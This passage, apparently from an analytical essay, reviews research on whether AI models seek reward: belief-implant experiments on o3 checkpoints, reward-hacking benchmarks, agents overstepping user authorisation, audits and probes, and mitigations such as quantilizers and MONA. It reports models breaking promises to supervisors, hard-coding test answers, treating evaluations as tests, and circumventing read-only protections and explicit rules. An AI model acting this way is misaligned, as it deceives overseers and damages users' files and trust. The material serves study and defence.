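Højmark and colleagues had two reasons for not telling the model in its prompt what the grader wanted, although that would have been much simpler. First, the beliefs were false and often absurd (one was that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop), so a model that read them in a prompt would probably not believe them. Second, a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted.

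They give examples of the second problem. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, also treated the conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted code in the style the user preferred. In the first case, at least, the model sided with users because it was seeking reward. Goals that had led to the same behavior in training did so again in the test, so an observer who counted only the model's choices would have reached the opposite conclusion about its goal.

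Models can still wonder whether they are being tested after training has implanted the beliefs. In one transcript, a retrained copy of OpenAI's o3 speculated that its task might be a check for consistent style, recalled that graders liked single quotation marks, and used them throughout. But its guess about what the test rewarded came from the training documents, so the guess helped the experiment. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting the implanted beliefs, though they are unsure whether the method will work on future models that might notice that their beliefs have been changed.

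### What the o3 checkpoints did

Before turning to o3, the researchers tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader when pleasing the grader conflicted with pleasing the user.

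Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing training had worked least well. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and an error of this kind would exaggerate reward-seeking. Comparisons between versions of a model are safer, because any bias in the documents should affect each version. The method did work by that standard, since the user-pleasing version favoured users more than the original did.

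They then took four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, two opposite sets of beliefs and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter little to a model writing code.

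On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. Gaps among the other three parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should probably have widened too. The rise was clear on the short Python problems, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks.

Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, and each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

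| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and then used the tool. The researchers say they picked their transcripts for effect. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

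The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed very little, perhaps because the checkpoint already assumed this, while documents saying that it rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both sets of documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. That could also explain part of the late checkpoint's drop to 9%, but not the gap between 87% and 9%, since both late copies were given text about honesty.

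The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time would have looked fairly trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test. But its behaviour depended on a belief about the grader, and the same checkpoint with the opposite belief broke its promise nearly 90% of the time. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures don't show how a finished model would behave. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training might not help much, since a reward-seeking model could change its beliefs about what the grader rewards without changing its preferences.

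### Reward hackers and a failed replication

The safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. These models were a useful independent check because developers can too easily tune a method to models they built themselves.

When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, the gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version, averaged over the three parties that opposed the grader. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi. Kimi's results on the promise-keeping task were too noisy to show much. The documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that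 the models had learned something broader than one trick.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that on a new model, a poor set-up and a real absence of reward-seeking would look the same. But their own evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, so Olmo's training may simply not have had that effect.

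### Seeking reward for its own sake or for something else

A model may want the grader's approval as a terminal goal or as an instrumental one, for instance because it expects that if it scores well, training will not change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these possibilities, since in both cases the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader.

The difference would matter once the grader could no longer influence the model. A model that wanted approval only to protect another goal would have no reason to keep earning it, and could pursue that goal instead. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would still seek it, and in the extreme might try to take control of the grading. An experimenter could try to tell the two apart by training a model to believe that a grader's scores would never again affect it, much as the observer satisfies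 the coffee robot's customer with tea. If the model still sought high scores, that would rule out only some instrumental motives, because it might want them for reasons unrelated to its own training.

The experiment's four parties also leave out other possible influences on o3. One is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, which might affect o3 more than the grader does.

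### A key with no door

The experimenters had to create a conflict between goals for the o3 checkpoints, but one arose in a maze in a smaller experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were among the best available. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

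Limited skill may explain some of the model's mistakes. It made more of them in bigger grids and in grids with more walls, and it picked up a key automatically by stepping on its square, so some pickups may have been accidents. But the grids without a door were easier than those with one, which it had solved perfectly. Also, 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key, while random errors on an open grid would do so about half the time.

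Perhaps, then, the model had come to treat a means as an end, and pursued keys whether or not there was anything to unlock. This goal would be weak, since the model left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. We can estimate how weak with the noisy-rationality formula. Suppose each run is a single choice. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time when this required no detour, so the key's value times β is ln(0.673/0.327), or about 0.72. It picked up the key 17% of the time when this required a detour, so the key's value minus the detour's penalty, times β, is ln(0.17/0.83), or about −1.59. The penalty times β is therefore 0.72 + 1.59 = 2.31, which makes the key's value a little under a third of the penalty. This assumes that β was the same in both sets of grids, which is doubtful because the model made far more mistakes in the grids with two paths.

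The third explanation is distraction. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't consistently suppress that association in favour of the task in its prompt. This fits the figures just as well, because the formula would give the same numbers for an agent drawn to keys without wanting them. Distraction seems the most likely explanation to me only in the sense that it requires the fewest assumptions. The grids could be used to test it.

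If the experimenters replaced the key with a meaningless symbol and the model still wandered towards it, the behaviour would have little to do with keys. If the model wandered only towards keys, the experimenters could tell the model it already had a key and see whether it stopped.

### What evidence from inside the model adds

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is the easiest internal evidence to collect. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anyone who relied only on this reasoning would therefore miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues add that such reasoning often doesn't match the final action.

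Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In the maze experiments, the better kind of probe correctly identified about 70% of the grid's squares from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

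These reconstructed maps help distinguish lack of skill from lack of a goal. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the grid as the model represents it, and on average 58% of the model's wrong moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. That figure is somewhat inflated, because there are only four possible moves and some will match a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probes evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid.

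Other probes were meant to detect the model's plans. Just before the model acted, they predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it started reasoning, they predicted the next move only 41.5% of the time but were better at predicting longer sequences. They got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to begin with a rough plan and then focus on the next step.

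None of this explains the key's effect. The map probes could label a square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding, but not as a key, and the researchers ran them on ordinary grids. A natural next step would be to run them on the grids with a useless key and see whether they label the key's square as a goal.

Reading information from a model also does not show that the model uses it. When parts of GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity were replaced with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's choice of moves changed only if the replacement was made in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

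Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has stronger evidence of this kind. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, but not whether approval was a goal in itself. A model whose only goal was to help its users might also keep track of how a grader would judge its work.

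Smith and colleagues point out that testing whether a detector can find deceptive intent inside a model is difficult because researchers need examples in which they already know the intent. They could train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, but it might just be reacting to the phrase without trying to deceive anyone. They could also ask a model to play a deceptive character, but it may only be following instructions. Labeling either example requires the kind of knowledge about goals that the detector was supposed to provide.

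### Searching for a planted behaviour

Audits avoid part of this difficulty because researchers plant something specific for the auditor to find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models over many turns of conversation. These target models had hidden behaviours written into their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

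Rosu and Wang ran into the problem of coinciding goals when they trained the auditor. They first rewarded it for uncovering concerning behaviour in production models, and then for correct findings about targets with a planted behaviour. In these attempts, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. They also had to include targets with no planted behaviour to stop the auditor from raising false alarms.

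With half of its training on such harmless targets, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6 at 13.1. A target can more easily recognise an unrealistic investigation as a test, and may then behave differently.

The trained auditor also coped with harder targets from AuditBench, a 2026 set of test models finetuned to have hidden behaviours. AuditBench had found that the auditing systems in production use largely failed on targets trained to resist discovery. A hidden behaviour is probably easier to find than a hidden objective, because an auditor who discovers that a model flatters its users still has to work out whether its goal is to please them, to please its grader, or to achieve something else that flattery serves.

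## Why stating a goal leaves unwanted means open

Even if an auditor could show that a model's goal was exactly the one its developers had stated, the model might still pursue it in a way the developers would object to, just as the agent on the grid could reach its corner by walking through wet paint.

### A thousand plans that meet the goal

Let M be the set of plans that meet a goal as stated, and let U be the plans in M that the goal's author would reject on seeing them. U is rarely empty, because the author has to think of an objectionable plan before excluding it. An agent that picks from M uniformly at random chooses a plan in U with probability |U|/|M|. But if the agent ranks the plans by some score, such as speed or cost, and takes the best one, it chooses an unwanted plan whenever the top plan is in U, however small U is.

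Suppose 1,000 plans meet the goal and only the ten highest-scoring ones are unacceptable. A plan chosen at random would be unacceptable 1% of the time, but a perfect optimiser would choose an unacceptable plan every time. Someone who checked 50 random plans before handing over the job would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. Suppose an agent draws n plans at random (allowing repeats) and carries out the best one. It goes wrong whenever the draw includes at least one of the ten, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. So searching more plans makes this agent worse by its author's standards, although its goal hasn't changed.

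The example assumes that the bad plans score best. If they were scattered at random through the ranking, the optimiser would also have only a 1% chance of going wrong. But respecting a limit usually lowers a plan's score. A builder who ignores the neighbours' sleep can work through the night and finish sooner, and that plan will score higher if only days are counted. There are plenty of exceptions, since the quickest way to do a job is sometimes also the most considerate. On the grid, the six shortest routes tied, so the paint survived one trip in three. If crossing the centre had improved the score by even a hundredth of a point, an agent that always took the best route would have ruined the paint on every trip.

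### Damage on the way, and success in name only

Two kinds of failure can follow. With a side effect, the agent achieves what the author wanted but does some harm along the way, as when a robot cleans the floor but breaks a vase. With reward hacking, the agent satisfies only the measure that stood in for what the author wanted, as when a robot sweeps the dirt under a rug so that the floor looks clean to a camera. The golfer in Suits's account of games who drops the ball in the hole by hand is doing something similar to reward hacking.

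*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, calls the first failure "harmful success". It warns that the finished task may reassure the user, who then has less reason to look for the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in office work. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed in advance which changes each request authorised. In set notation,

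collateral damage = changes made \ (changes authorised ∪ routine bookkeeping),

where the backslash means "leaving out". In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and a model oversteps if it also comments on the company's internal ticket about the outage.

The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successes included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% overstates the problem of side effects because 45 of the tasks were ambiguous. One asked for "the" email from a colleague when two emails fitted the description. The model should have asked which one was meant, but the scoring counted the goal as met whatever the model did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successes included an unauthorised change. The published rates imply that models made unauthorised changes in about 145 runs on these clearer tasks and failed the task in about 85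 of those runs. Those 85 look more like cases of a model changing the wrong thing than of a model doing the task and then something extra.

### Forbidding one plan at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why forbidding a bad plan may achieve little. If an agent ranks plan X first and someone adds a penalty to exclude it, the agent may next choose X′, the plan most like X that avoids the penalty. X′ probably still has whatever made X score well. For example, an AI system that maximises human happiness but is forbidden to give people heroin will probably find another drug, or some other trick, with much the same effect.

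In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose the author forbids each bad plan after the optimiser has tried it.

| Plans forbidden so far | Random choice goes wrong | Optimiser goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The first nine prohibitions only change which bad plan the optimiser carries out, and the author has to notice each harm before writing the next prohibition. If the agent later acquires new skills, it will have new plans, and the best of those may be unacceptable too. One broad prohibition might rule out all ten bad plans, but it would probably also rule out some of the 990 good ones.

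In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, but they allowed Eurisko to use warships as tenders and swap them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers then made swapping slower. Lenat reported that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and that in one new design a damaged ship would sink itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

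*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models looked for loopholes in rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, while the researchers added patches during training. Scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds. Later outputs that scored poorly often fit the wording of the patch but still used the same exploit. The researchers attribute this to patches that targeted how an exploit looked instead of how it worked.

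Yudkowsky's argument depends on three conditions. First, the agent has to be searching for whatever serves its goal, because an agent that had only memorised X would have no X′ to turn to. Second, the setting has to be too rich for the author to check every neighbouring plan. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because anyone can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the agent must lack a complete specification of what the author values.

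Chess does not meet the last condition. A programmer can state exactly what counts as checkmate, so a program that wins by moves nobody foresaw has done nothing the programmer would reject. This holds only while the program can only make legal moves. If it could also alter the record of the game, it would have means that the definition of checkmate does not cover. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some bad reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge. The goal is fully specified here too, but the program plans badly.

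Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem about planners and reward functions, proposed that an AI could learn which means are unwanted by generalising from specific prohibitions. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after the next prohibition a red one. Without a rule for every colour, the robot could infer from these prohibitions that it should not break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that a system with enough varied examples could work out limits quite unlike the ones it had seen, but he was unsure whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the people who set them.

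The robot now has the same problem as the observers of behaviour in earlier sections. Its three prohibitions fit "don't break vases", but they also fit "don't break anything valuable" and "don't break anything the owner will notice". Which rule it infers depends on its prior assumptions about what owners want. A language model has an advantage over a robot that starts with no background knowledge, because it was trained on a great deal of text about how people feel about their belongings.

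### Passing the tests without doing the job

Software provides the clearest measurements of reward hacking, because a developer can give an agent some tests to check its work and hold others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests checked each feature separately. The held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and required nothing that the written specification did not. The measure is

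Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two. Larger programs had larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

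Four of the programs show how different the causes can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first two came from the same run. The agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, and later a fake one that recognised the test programs and returned stored answers. An automated search chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the fake, which scored best even though it was unacceptable.

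The database contained no such trick. The agent had built each feature separately, and the features did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and when they sorted the failures by type, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The supervised compiler handled nearly all valid programs correctly but also accepted many invalid ones, which its developers' tests had never covered. The "reward hacking gap" in *SpecBench* is therefore better read as the amount by which visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

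An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper as an appendix, examined the effect of more search on agents trying to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This resembles the rise in the example with 1,000 plans, although the cause may differ, since an agent that has already found the real improvements has only false ones left.

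*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task eight times. On tasks where the researchers could compare the two scores, the finished work scored 18 points higher on cases the agents could see than on hidden ones. Without two tasks whose practice data came from a different setting by design, the gap was 12 points. The researchers also had language models read every attempt for signs that an agent had pursued the score without doing the engineering, and checked by hand each case they counted. They found this behavior in 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%), and none of the efforts to tamper with the grading raised a score.

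Other studies give very different rates. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ran from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

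These rates should not be compared directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms. It recommends that researchers report how much opportunity a model had to inspect the tests and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

### A different goal, a misunderstanding or a lack of ability

An agent that uses an unwanted means may want something its user doesn't. It may also have misread what the user wanted, or have been unable to do any better. Changing the instructions, the task or the model can help separate these explanations. If the agent misunderstood, it should stop once someone rules out the unwanted means. If it lacked the ability, ruling out the means won't help much, but an easier task or a stronger model will. An agent with a different goal could keep using the unwanted means after both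 kinds of change.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first possibility. Each task was a harmless request that contained a trap, such as tidying a folder in which one old file holds the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to. When the researchers deleted only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. Most of this overstepping looks like misunderstanding, because the agent respected the limits when the prompt stated them.

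Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found one model that sometimes broke an explicit rule. They had three models continue 100 real coding sessions. Each model had to change a file that turned out to be read-only, and it got round the protection in 87 to 94 of the sessions. The models may have mistaken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

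In one of these cases, Kimi called the rule a hard constraint, so it evidently understood the wording, but it then reasoned that it needed to work around the rule. In another, it began to remove the protection, reread the rule, and then took the nearest unblocked plan, making its change in a file the rule did not cover. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) also reports that agents sometimes refer to instructions not to cheat while ignoring them. But these cases don't establish a goal opposed to the user's. Kimi may care more about finishing the task than about following the rule, or it may have a habit of clearing errors, which the rule does not reliably interrupt.

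Obedience is also ambiguous, because a model that seeks reward would follow a written rule too if it expected its grader to check. A model can even behave well by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from a set of simple grid games. In one game, a square could switch the agent off, and a hidden score rewarded agents that did not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it.

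In another of their games, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single square. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. But the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it moves, had scored 48 without that instruction. Skill at working out the task made a bigger difference than stating the goal did.

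Lack of ability also seems to explain much of the gap between visible and held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible tests. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had been able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agents struggled to meet so many demands at once.

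The forecasts in *OWE-Bench* support the same conclusion. An agent that had knowingly written its program for the visible cases should expect it to do badly on others. But when Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict their own results, the models expected a gap of only 5.5 points between their visible and hidden scores, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. They could have been lying, but more likely they did not know that they had written their programs for the visible cases.

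The compiler with stored answers is harder to excuse, since an agent able to write a real compiler must have had some grasp of the difference. Even so, it need not have aimed to deceive anyone. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training could produce such behaviour by rewarding only a correct final answer. Guessing and checking then beats giving up, and an answer found by luck earns the same reward as one that was derived. A model could learn from this that whatever gets the answer accepted counts as solving the problem. Thaman, whom MIRI quotes, found an explicit written rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes and suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This is equally consistent with a model that misunderstands its task and one that is making excuses.

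### What freedom over means is worth

An agent limited to means its user had already thought of would be little help to someone who doesn't know how to do the job. On the aircraft task in *OWE-Bench*, the agents received a brief, a working design to improve and a catalogue of parts, but had no access to the simulator used to judge the result. One of 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the highest performance the researchers thought attainable, through choices nobody had specified. Whether a surprising plan is welcome can also depend on the person. Eurisko's ship swaps annoyed the tournament's organisers but would have delighted a player who wanted to win.

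In the example with 1,000 plans, the author could safely approve one familiar plan and forbid the rest, but that would waste most of the agent's skill. The author wants the eleventh-best plan. The agent can find it without ten prohibitions only if it can recognize for itself what is wrong with the ten plans ranked above it.

Current models can often meet requirements that a request leaves unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a phone assistant, each with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks the assistant to "delete old documents to free up space" does not want it to delete current projects or files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of cases and about 73% of the requirements in an average case. The second figure somewhat overstates how well it met unstated requirements, because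 some of the requirements counted were parts of the job that the user had asked for outright. Both figures also understate how well models do on ordinary requests, because the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and did not let models ask questions.

The other studies are also fairly encouraging when we look at how often agents behaved well. About 96% of successful runs on the clearer office tasks stayed within what the user had authorised. In Lim and Neo's main experiment, which steered each session towards a temptation, roughly seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score for overreach.

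Small rates add up over repeated use, however. If 4.1% of successful tasks include an unauthorised change, and tasks are independent, then a user whose agent completes 20 of them has about a 57% chance of at least one such change. The figure for everyday office work is probably lower, because every task in the study included a deliberate trap.

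## Ways of limiting the means an AI system may use

An optimiser that is forbidden one bad plan can move on to the next, so researchers have looked for limits that don't require anyone to foresee every bad plan. A system can treat such a limit as part of its goal, like a mountaineer who refuses a helicopter because arriving by air would count as failure. It can also treat the limit as an obstacle, like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras and so has a reason to look for a road without them. Designers would like AI systems to treat limits as part of the goal, but some of their methods should work even on systems that treat them as obstacles.

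### Choosing among typical plans

An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan may find harmful plans that people would hardly ever think of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. The designer specifies a score, a fraction q and a trusted source of plans, such as a model that imitates human traders. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

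1. Rank the plans from best to worst by score.
2. Go down the ranking until the plans collected make up a fraction q of what the source would produce.
3. Pick one of the collected plans at random, in proportion to how likely the source is to produce it.

Let b(x) be the probability that the source produces plan x, and p(x) the probability that the quantilizer does. Plans outside the top fraction have p(x) = 0, and those inside have p(x) = b(x)/q, so p(x) is never more than b(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, then multiplying by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

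Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(x)h(x).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the source's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. If 1% of the source's plans are unacceptable and q is 0.1, the quantilizer has at most a 10% chance of choosing an unacceptable plan.

A quantilizer reaches this bound exactly in the example with 1,000 plans, where the ten best-scoring plans are unacceptable. The table assumes that the source is equally likely to produce each plan.

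| q | Plans it may pick | Chance of an unacceptable plan | Average rank of the plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 500.5 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% | 250.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 50.5 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50% | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

No method can improve on this trade-off without some information about which plans are harmful. If a single plan accounts for all the harm, an agent can stay within the bound only by choosing that plan at most 1/q times as often as the source does. An agent that doesn't know which plan it is must apply the same limit to every plan. The quantilizer does this while giving the best-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

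The drawback is that the quantilizer can't be very inventive. At q = 0.1, a plan that the source would produce once in a million attempts comes up at most once in 100,000, however good it is. An agent that drew ten plans from the source and carried out the best would do about as well, with about the same risk. A 10% risk on each of 20 independent tasks gives an 88% chance that at least one goes wrong. If the agent quantilizes each step separately instead of choosing a whole plan, the factors multiply, so three steps at q = 0.1 could do up to 1,000 times the source's harm.

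The quantilizer's score still ranks the unacceptable plans highest, so the limit is not part of its objective. But it doesn't search for ways around the limit, because it picks at random from its shortlist. The designer is the one tempted to weaken the limit, because they can always get better-scoring plans by lowering q.

### Charging for side effects

Another approach subtracts a penalty for disturbing the world. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measure disturbance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, called auxiliary goals. The agent maximises

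R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/C) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and C puts it on a standard scale. C can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing.

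Suppose a robot can save two moves, worth 1 point each, by walking through a vase. It has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 points if it stands still, so C is 20. Breaking the vase makes the first goal impossible and does not affect the other two. The penalty is λ × 10/20, so the robot will go round the vase if λ is more than 4.

The designer doesn't have to list vases among the things to protect. In one of Turner and colleagues' test grids, an agent rewarded only for the task pushed a crate into a corner, where it was stuck permanently, because that was the shortest route to the exit. An agent with the penalty took a longer route and left the crate movable, even though its auxiliary goals were random. Random goals can work because a stuck crate rules out many future states at once, and most goals give some value to at least one of them.

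The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disabled its own off-switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal, so the penalty would apply to that too. But useful work also changes what an agent can do, and if λ is too high, the best policy is to do nothing. The penalty can also miss harm that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. For example, an office assistant that forwards a confidential email may be just as capable afterwards.

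The penalty is part of the reward function, so in one sense the agent pursues the limit along with the task. But it pursues a low measured penalty, which it may be able to achieve without keeping the disturbance small. Stuart Armstrong has described how an agent might build a second agent to do the work and then restrict its own movements, so that its own measured abilities hardly change. It would have a reason to do this whenever the reward for the task was large enough.

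### Judging steps as well as results

A grader that checks only the final answer rewards every means of reaching it. With process supervision, the designer rewards each step instead. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried both methods on school mathematics problems. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated that feedback. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

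Rewarding steps does not stop an agent from using one step to make a later one easier to score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave a language model programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, which earned a reward for being valid and correct, and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem well. With made-up numbers, the incentive looks like this:

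| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivially easy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so it favours the easy tests. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, trains each step only on its own reward:

choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. When it writes the tests, the easy ones and the thorough ones both earn 1, so training does not favour the easy ones, and it favours the thorough ones only if the overseer rates them higher.

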